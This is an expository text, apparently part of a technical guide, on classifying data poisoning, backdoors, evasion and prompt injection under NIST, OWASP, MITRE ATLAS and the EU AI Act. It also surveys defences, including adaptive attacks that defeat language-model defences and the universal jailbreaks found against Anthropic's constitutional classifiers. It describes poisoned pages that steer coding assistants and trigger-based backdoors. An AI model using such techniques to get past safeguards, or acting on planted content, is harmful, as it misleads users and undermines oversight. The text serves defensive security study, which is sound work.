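The argument for calling these cases poisoning is that the attacker acts in advance, doesn't control the later question, and corrupts a source that the operator trusts. The operator can inspect that source before anyone asks a question, much as a developer can inspect training data. The argument is strongest for agent memory, because the system selects and rewrites the attacker's text and then treats the result as its own knowledge.

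Much of the disagreement is about whether the target is the trained model or the whole system, including its stored text. Poisoned retrieval and poisoned memory resemble evasion if the target is the model, and poisoning if it is the whole system.

### Removing the crafted material

In practice, a defender who has found the attacker's material can ask whether removing it without retraining the model would stop the harm.

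In the toy classifier, the boundary stays at 6.08 after the seven poisoned points are deleted from the dataset, until someone recomputes the means. Likewise, a network that has already learned from Fowl's pictures stays broken after the developer deletes the files. By contrast, when an evader moves the point at 6 across the boundary, moving it back restores the right answer at once. A universal perturbation also has no effect once it is removed from the image, however many times the attacker has used it before.

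A backdoor shares features with both attacks. Taking the sticker off a stop sign corrects that one reading, but the model will still misread the next stop sign that has one, even if the developer has deleted every poisoned photograph from the training data.

The question works less well for model poisoning, where the altered parameters are the crafted material. A developer who has a clean copy of the model can restore it without any training. This isn't possible if the developer averaged a malicious update into a shared model and kept no earlier version.

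For a poisoned document collection, deleting the planted passages is enough, so on this test the attack belongs with evasion. Attacks on agent memory usually do too, but the crafted material then includes more than the web page where the attack began. The agent may have saved a summary of the page, merged it with a genuine note and passed it to another agent, and the operator has to find every copy. If the operator has since trained a model on the agent's conversations, deleting the copies is no longer enough.

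## How risk taxonomies and laws group the two

A security team that finds a planted document has to classify the attack, and the label often determines who handles it and how. Many teams take their labels from a published taxonomy. The main taxonomies agree on how to classify mislabelled training pictures and stickers on road signs, but differ on retrieved documents and downloaded models.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

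*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues (2006) introduced the basic division between causative attacks, which influence the training data and so change what the system learns, and exploratory attacks, which probe or analyse the trained system without influencing its training. The paper also classifies attacks by whether they are targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate, and by whether they violate integrity or availability, which gives eight types in all. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which Nelson and Barreno published two years later, is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability.

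Data poisoning is a causative attack and evasion is an exploratory one, but the exploratory category is broader than evasion. It also includes probing a model for confidential information, which later writers usually treat as a privacy attack. Model poisoning is harder to classify because a supplier who overwrites stored weights changes the model without influencing any training data.

Later taxonomies make the same division under other names. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. The AI Exchange, an online guide from OWASP, separates "threats through use" from threats during development. Backdoors involve both, so the guide has a subsection called "Evasion after data poisoning" under threats through use, although the poisoning happens during development.

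### NIST's categories and identifiers

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities: training data control, model control, test input control, source code control, query access and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction on the attacker that defines clean-label poisoning. The document is voluntary guidance.

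Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning for both predictive and generative AI, but they list evasion, which uses adversarial examples, only for predictive AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, and the list for it also includes privacy attacks. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and the list for it also includes direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

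In the 2025 edition, NIST added an index that gives each attack an identifier beginning with NISTAML. The table shows the entries on poisoning and crafted inputs.

| Attack | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity (.022, or .025 if black-box) | No entry |
| Prompt injection | No entry | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse (.018) |
| Indirect prompt injection | No entry | Availability, integrity and privacy (.015) |
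| Data poisoning | Availability (.013) | Availability and integrity (.013) |
| Clean-label poisoning | Availability and integrity (.012) | No entry |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity (.024) | Integrity (.024) |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity (.023) | Integrity and privacy (.023) |
| Model poisoning | Availability (.011), integrity (.026) and supply chain (.051) | Supply chain (.051) |

Language models can have adversarial examples even though the generative column does not list evasion. Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. A language model that filters spam would therefore belong in the predictive column. Their chapter on predictive AI includes, as a case of evasion in text, the example of drawing a forbidden word with keyboard characters to get past a chatbot, though under the index this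 would be prompt injection.

The split still makes sense. A person who gets around a chatbot's refusals wants it to do something its developer has forbidden, and the index lists this as a separate goal, called misuse. That goal doesn't apply to an image classifier that only outputs "cat" or "dog", because it has no forbidden abilities.

The numbering is less consistent, because clean-label poisoning keeps one identifier under two goals, while model poisoning gets a new one under each heading. A search of incident records for .026 would miss model poisoning filed under .011 or .051. Supply chain is also the only heading that describes the attacker's route instead of a goal. Selling an image classifier with a backdoor therefore fits .026 by goal and .051 by route.

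The index also contains an error on page x, which NIST reported in a note dated 3 June 2025 on the publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST left the correction to a future revision and did not name the affected entry in the note. Page x holds all the entries for predictive AI, including the three for model poisoning, and the first few for generative AI. Anyone building a database on these identifiers should therefore first check NIST's list of pending changes. NIST (2025) said at release that it planned to update the document every year.

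### OWASP's poisoning category

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. Its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models, published in 2023, included an entry called "Training Data Poisoning". CrowdStrike describes the entry as covering harmful or misleading data in a training corpus or fine-tuning dataset.

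In the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry "Data and Model Poisoning" and ranked it fourth. It expanded the entry to cover embedding data (text converted into lists of numbers so that a system can search it by meaning) and models from shared repositories, including files with hidden malware. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language-model applications, interpreted the change to mean that poisoning now covered retrieval from external sources as well as training.

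OWASP's 2025 entry also includes examples that don't require an attacker, such as users who accidentally reveal confidential information that later appears in a model's answers, and developers who train on unverified data. OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack but lists degraded performance among its common effects, which Vassilev and colleagues would count as a loss of availability.

Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth in the latest edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. This is weak evidence that the danger has changed, because poisoning and supply-chain risks both moved down when excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

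OWASP also changed how it calculates the ranking. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote by practitioners now counts for three-quarters of the result and recorded incidents for a quarter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of the 7,714 collected had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. On incidents alone it would not have made the list, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP says that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare or if victims didn't report them. Poisoning is probably under-reported too, because a vulnerability database is better suited to recording a flaw in a named piece of software than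 a training corpus that somebody secretly corrupted.

The new edition also changes what counts as poisoning. Invicti notes that the poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, the entry covers pre-training, fine-tuning, the creation of embeddings, retrieval, and any system that keeps learning from unchecked content. The guide discusses pickle files under supply-chain risks instead.

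These categories overlap. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP describes poisoned search results under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" and tampered third-party models under supply chain, rather than under the poisoning entry. HackerDNA's description of the poisoning entry includes corrupted "model artifacts", so a downloaded model with a backdoor can fit both poisoning and supply chain. A poisoned document that a model retrieves can fit three entries, because HackerDNA's first example of prompt injection is a poisoned wiki page.

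### Why the list has no entry for adversarial examples

OWASP wrote the list for people who build applications on language models, whereas the best-known adversarial examples fool classifiers. Prompt injection takes their place and ranks first on the list. OWASP defines it broadly, as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input can be an image and doesn't have to make sense to a person, so the definition covers both a nonsense string optimised to defeat a chatbot's refusals and a picture with hidden instructions.

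Ordinary misclassification fits less easily under prompt injection. Suppose a company uses a language model as a spam filter, and a spammer rewords a message until it gets through. The message contains no instructions, and the model still does its assigned task but gets the answer wrong. One could stretch the definition of prompt injection to cover this, but OWASP's main advice, to limit what a fooled model can do, would not help much because the harm comes from the wrong answer itself.

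OWASP covers adversarial examples elsewhere. Its AI Exchange has a section on evasion, with separate parts for attackers who can see inside the model and those who cannot. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10, a draft from 2023, begins with "Input Manipulation Attack", which includes adversarial examples. The draft also lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately, as the security company Vectra AI notes in *Data poisoning*. Vectra AI considers it a factual error to confuse these two kinds of poisoning in federated learning.

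So the absence matters mainly to a developer who treats the language-model list as complete. An insurance app might have a customer chatbot and an image classifier that assesses photographs of damaged cars. The list covers the chatbot, but the developer would need another guide for the classifier.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its tactics follow the progress of an attack and are the attacker's aims at each step, such as gaining access or staying in the system. Its techniques are ways of achieving those aims, and include "Poison Training Data", "Craft Adversarial Data" and "RAG Poisoning" (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation).

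In ATLAS, a single attack can involve several techniques, and a technique can serve more than one tactic. This suits backdoors because an analyst can record the poisoned data, the altered model and the later use of the trigger as separate steps, without deciding whether the whole attack belongs to training or use. However, ATLAS is less useful for counting attacks by type, since one attack can appear under several headings.

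ATLAS also collects case studies of both real attacks and demonstrations, including the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Vassilev and colleagues cite several of its evasion cases, stressing that these were researchers' demonstrations and did not lead to attacks in the wild. In one, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email-protection model and used it to work out how to get past the original.

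### The EU AI Act and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these schemes with legal force. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, a provider must take measures against these attacks:

- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating the training data set;
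- model poisoning, which it describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which it describes as inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The Act thus covers both poisoning and adversarial examples in one duty. A provider can't satisfy it by showing that the training data were clean if someone can still fool the finished system with a sticker. But the words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, so a company that trains only on its own records and gives outsiders no access to them could argue that it needs little protection against data poisoning.

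This paragraph of the Act uses the term "model poisoning" more narrowly than NIST's taxonomy does. It refers to pre-trained components, which don't obviously include a malicious update in federated learning or a finished model whose weights an intruder has overwritten. The general duty to resist interference by outsiders should still cover both. The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection, but a prompt that makes a system go wrong fits its description of an adversarial example reasonably well.

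Article 15(5) applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Its duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

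The Act does not specify how large a perturbation or how much poisoning a system must withstand. European technical standards are supposed to supply more of this detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, co-edits the work on the Act at CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. He is also working on two international standards, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy. The Exchange's categories may therefore influence the standards that companies eventually have to meet.

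ETSI, another European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. They consist of 13 principles arranged by life-cycle stage, from design to retirement, so a company can follow them without first deciding what type of attack it faces.

### Three cases under each scheme

An attacker could publish a web page falsely claiming that programmers should replace a common software library with one the attacker controls. A developer might scrape the page and use it to pre-train a language model, or a programming assistant that was never trained on the page might retrieve it while answering a question. A similar attack could happen without a web page if a company downloads a model that its supplier has trained to recommend the malicious library whenever a trigger phrase appears.

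None of the schemes was written with exactly these examples in mind, so some entries in the table are the closest fit.

| Scheme | Page used in pre-training | Page retrieved during use | Backdoored download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative | Exploratory | Causative, if the supplier poisoned the training data |
| NIST | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Model poisoning, under supply chain |
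| OWASP, 2025 | Data and model poisoning | Prompt injection, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning |
| OWASP, 2026 | Data and model poisoning | Prompt injection, poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data | RAG Poisoning, plus prompt injection if the page contains instructions | AI Supply Chain Compromise, plus a technique for altering the model |
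| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Data poisoning | Adversarial example | Model poisoning, if the company trains the model further |

**The page in the training data.** All the schemes classify this as poisoning or something very close to it, so a company would probably choose similar controls under any of them, such as checking where data came from and filtering it before training. NIST's chapter on generative AI lists both data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, but the index in the same document lists only model poisoning there. A purchasing department that used the index to find its responsibilities could overlook the data it buys.

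The label makes the most difference for the retrieved page. A team that files the page under prompt injection will follow OWASP's advice for 2026 and limit what the assistant can do after someone has fooled it. This could stop the assistant from installing the malicious library by itself, but a programmer could still read the false recommendation and install the library by hand.

A team that classifies the page as poisoning is more likely to check the sources that the assistant can search. Checking sources works well for a company's own document collection, but much less well for the open web, where a page can change after somebody has approved it. The team may also choose the wrong repair because of the label. HackerDNA advises responding to poisoning by rechecking the data, retraining the model or replacing it, but here the team only needs to stop the assistant from retrieving the page.

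OWASP's 2025 advice on poisoning could increase the risk. It recommends retrieval during use to reduce false answers, and suggests keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database so that developers can correct it without retraining. Both measures are sensible if the danger lies in the training data, but they also let an attacker who can write to the database, or to a page that the system retrieves, directly influence the model's answers.

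Some guides avoid the problem by treating retrieved text separately. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) draws on both ATLAS and OWASP but assesses retrieval-system poisoning as a separate risk. The AI Exchange has a separate control for the integrity of retrieved data. For agents with a memory, OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends recording who or what wrote each entry, when, and from which source, so that an investigator can trace a poisoned entry.

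A company that classes a backdoored model download as a supply-chain risk will concentrate on where the model came from. It might check the digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it. This protects against an intruder who swaps the file, but not against a dishonest supplier, whose signature would be valid.

Classifying a backdoored model as poisoning directs attention to the model's behaviour, although HackerDNA warns that testing alone gives weak assurance against a dormant backdoor. A company that thinks only of data poisoning might inspect its own fine-tuning examples when the problem lies elsewhere. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* distinguishes data poisoning from tampering with a model in the developer's own environment and from tampering by a supplier. For agents, it recommends a documented chain of custody, reproducible training,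 and adversarial testing before release.

Under the AI Act, the outcome may depend on how the company uses the downloaded model. If the company fine-tunes it for a high-risk use, the model is a pre-trained component used in training, and the Act's description of model poisoning fits exactly. If the company puts the model into service unchanged, the case has to fall under the general duty to resist outsiders, and it is less clear whether a supplier counts as an outsider.

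Cross-references between the schemes are incomplete. OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Two of the nine are NIST documents, but according to Invicti's list, neither is AI 100-2, which contains the detailed taxonomy of attacks. To translate an OWASP label into a NISTAML identifier, a company therefore has to look at the attack itself and record at least what the attacker changed and how they got access to it.

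## Defending against adversarial examples

Most published defences against evasion have failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Vassilev and colleagues list three kinds that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and need extra computing power.

### Adversarial training

An attacker looks for the perturbation that makes a finished model's loss largest. In adversarial training, the developer runs the same search during training and adjusts the parameters to make the resulting loss small. With w again for the parameters, d for the perturbation and e for the budget, the developer's problem is:

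minimise over w the average of [ max L(w, x + d, y) over ‖d‖ ≤ e ]

The average runs over the training examples. This is a min-max problem, because the developer minimises a quantity that the attacker maximises. In practice the developer alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the model's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
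4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

Making the adversarial examples once and adding them to the training data would take much less computation, but the model would resist those examples and remain vulnerable to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) concludes that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when the attack runs inside the training loop, and then only against the kind of attack used there.

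Adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on non-robust features. On the attacked images, these features are on average correlated with the wrong class, so relying on them raises the loss that training minimizes.

The search makes training slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Robust models also need more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the team added 300 million images from an image generator. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

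Training with a one-step attack would save most of the extra computation, but it is unreliable. The model sometimes learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its resistance to attacks with more steps, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method failed this way in half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and the models classified about 50 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The only method in the comparison that did better used several attack steps and needed several times as much computation.

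### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after these attacks, and its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered.

The most robust model on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent against attacks that change each colour value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03), and a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models and found that the newest robust model dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust model in each of the leaderboard's four categories, next to the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model.

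| Images | Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in the Euclidean norm | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set all four records by modifying adversarially trained models. The method replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, which removes many of an attacker's small changes. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 2.5 stays as it is. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy above the 73.71 per cent that Bartoldson's team had reached.

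A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 46.95 per cent at a budget of 8/255 to 33.30 per cent at 12/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255, which is barely better than guessing.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. This doesn't displace the leaderboard record, because the model is partly random and its developers tested it with a different version of AutoAttack. The figure is also self-reported.

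Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will solve the problem. They trained many models of different sizes and extrapolated from the results, which suggested that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some of these seemed to show a different one. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49 per cent instead of 73.71. The study was small, but it shows that even a perturbation budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the correct label.

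### The trade-off with ordinary accuracy

The gap between robust and ordinary models in the table overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though only ten CIFAR-100 models had an exact match.

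If non-robust features carry real information, as Ilyas's experiments indicate, a robust model should lose some accuracy because it cannot use them. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that the trade-off is inherent, and other work claiming that better training can reduce it.

Whether it is worth giving up accuracy on clean images for robustness depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5 per cent of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, while the most robust model gets 93.6 per cent of clean images and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones right. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes only when attackers have altered more than about 7 per cent of the images. A spam filter may face attacks that often, but a program that sorts holiday photographs won't. Mistakes are rarely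 equally harmful, however, and one that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than a random one.

### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy on a benchmark is not a guarantee. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

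The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. The system's answer stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 1.28 and R is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

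The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a straight boundary. If an input lies 0.64 from the boundary, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, a noisy copy crosses it 10 per cent of the time. An attacker can move the input onto the boundary with a change of 0.64. Half the noisy copies then fall on each side, so neither class has a majority. The proof shows that a boundary of any other shape with the same p would require at least as large a change.

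The system cannot measure p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from the copies it has classified. If 100 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and with σ at 0.5 the radius is 0.75. The radius rises only to 1.23 with 1,000 unanimous copies and to 1.60 with 10,000. More noise would also extend the radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise the object. According to Vassilev and colleagues, one later method removes most of the noise with an image-generating model, then passes the result to an ordinary, accurate classifier.

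The certificate guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that confidently labels a cat as a dog can have a large certified radius. Some inputs get no useful certificate because the classifier doesn't give their noisy copies the same label often enough.

A radius of 0.64 also allows only a small change to each colour value if the attacker changes them all equally. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so each could change by at most 0.64 / √3,072, or about 3/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is less than half a brightness level per value.

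Large changes to a few pixels fall outside the certified limit too. Turning one black pixel white raises its three colour values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of √3, or about 1.73. The certificate therefore does not protect against a sticker on a road sign. Rotating a picture or rewording an email can also exceed the limit without changing the correct answer.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a property of the network itself, without adding noise. One approach computes the range of values each unit can produce when the input varies within the budget.

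Suppose a unit subtracts one pixel from another. If the first pixel can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The verifier passes such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If two units both copy the first pixel and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess grows through the layers until the verifier can't prove robustness even where the network is robust.

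An exact method avoids this by considering cases separately. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Thirty such units can have more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. Good algorithms rule out most combinations early, but Vassilev and colleagues list poor scalability and the amount of computation required among the main limits of verification. Many verifiers also support only certain mathematical operations.

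These limits still shape research. Like other recent work, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests a network with only seven layers on small images. Its main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, a lower bound, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, an upper bound.

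Randomised smoothing works on much larger models because the proof depends only on the classifier's outputs, not its internal workings. However, its certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and users have to run the model many times for each answer.

### Detecting suspect inputs

A system could try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that this is about as hard as classifying them correctly, because a reliable detector can be converted into a robust classifier.

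Suppose a detector accepts every clean input x, and any input within distance e of x either triggers the detector or gets the right label from the classifier. An attacker moves x by at most e/2, to a point z. The defender searches all points within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses the classifier's label for that point. The search must succeed because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within e of x and doesn't trigger the detector, so its label is right.

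A near-perfect detector for a budget of 8/255 therefore implies, in principle, a near-perfect classifier for 4/255. The search could take impossibly long, so the argument doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it is a good reason to doubt detectors that appear to do much better than the best robust classifiers.

Detectors also fail because most are models themselves, and an attacker who knows about one can look for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier.

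### Why testing with adaptive attacks matters

A defence can stop a particular attack without making the model more robust. Suppose the toy classifier rounded every input to the nearest whole number before classifying it. The gradient of its loss would then be zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack starting at 6 would never move. But moving the point to 4.4 would still change its label from B to A. Researchers call this kind of defence gradient masking. An adaptive attack gets around it by using a different search method or a smooth approximation of the model.

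Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later researchers defeated several defences that relied on masked gradients. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then defeated 13 more defences. In October 2025, Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported on 12 defences for language models, none of which withstood attack.

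These studies do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. But many of those defences had looked strong in their developers' own tests. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, and Nasr's team raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them.

AutoAttack has made weak tests of image classifiers less common. One of its four attacks uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone is unlikely to defeat it. Some caution is still needed about the leading CIFAR-10 result, because the model uses MeanSparse, which makes the network flat around each feature's average and so hides some of the gradient. Even if MeanSparse's whole advantage came from this masking, the record would only fall back to 73.71 per cent.

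No comparable standard attack exists for language models. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on a selection of defences. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against people. The researchers argue that testing can never prove a defence secure.

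### Training language models to resist attacks

Some of the 12 language-model defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | Defences tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or repeating instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
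| Screening with a separate detector | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | 95% for one, every case tested for the other |

Training a model on attacks worked little better than adding a few sentences to its prompt. Against one model trained to ignore planted instructions, 2 per cent of attacks from a fixed set succeeded, but 96 per cent of attacks designed for that model did. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early failures to defend image models, when developers trained on adversarial examples made in advance.

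Running the attack inside the training loop is much harder for text than for images. An image attack can follow the gradient and needs about ten steps. A well-known text attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise a 20-token passage. Repeating that for every training example would take an enormous amount of computation. The model would also learn to resist only the attacks that the search could find, and people often find others.

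### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can instead leave the language model as it is and use separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its developers write a "constitution" that defines allowed and forbidden content, then use it to generate artificial training examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it. To cover a new threat, the developers can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

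Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. They also found a structural weakness, because the classifier that checked answers did not receive the prompt, and some harmful answers are recognisable only alongside the question. They therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together.

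The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more compute than the old pair, so the team put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of the traffic. False alarms are tolerable at this stage because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

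In the final version, a linear probe does the first check by computing a weighted sum of the language model's internal values, which the model calculates anyway. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

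Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

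| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's cost saving is much clearer than its security gain. If the earlier pair still added 23 per cent to the cost of running the language model, the final system would add less than 1 per cent. But there were too few successful attacks to rank the systems reliably. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also protected different language models, and the questions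 and payments changed between some of the tests.

In roughly 1,700 hours of work, no tester found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in such detail. The same was true of the previous version until experts outside the payment scheme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks. The final system may have similar undiscovered weaknesses.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the system block anyone. They compare this with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but in their own measurements the earlier pair of classifiers refused only 0.073 per cent, so the improvement may be much smaller than that comparison suggests. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, which would make the rate of false refusals even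 lower. Scientists may face more false refusals than the average suggests, though, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

These results look far better than those of the four detectors that Nasr's team defeated, but the tests were very different. Three of those detectors were small models built to catch prompt injections on any subject, and the automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Anthropic's classifiers, which Nasr's team did not test, are larger and look for a narrow range of content, and an attack had to work on most of the questions to count as high-risk.

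Even an imperfect classifier can make an attack less useful, because attackers have to disguise their requests and the disguise makes the language model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a disguise, but only 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. The difference between the two worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

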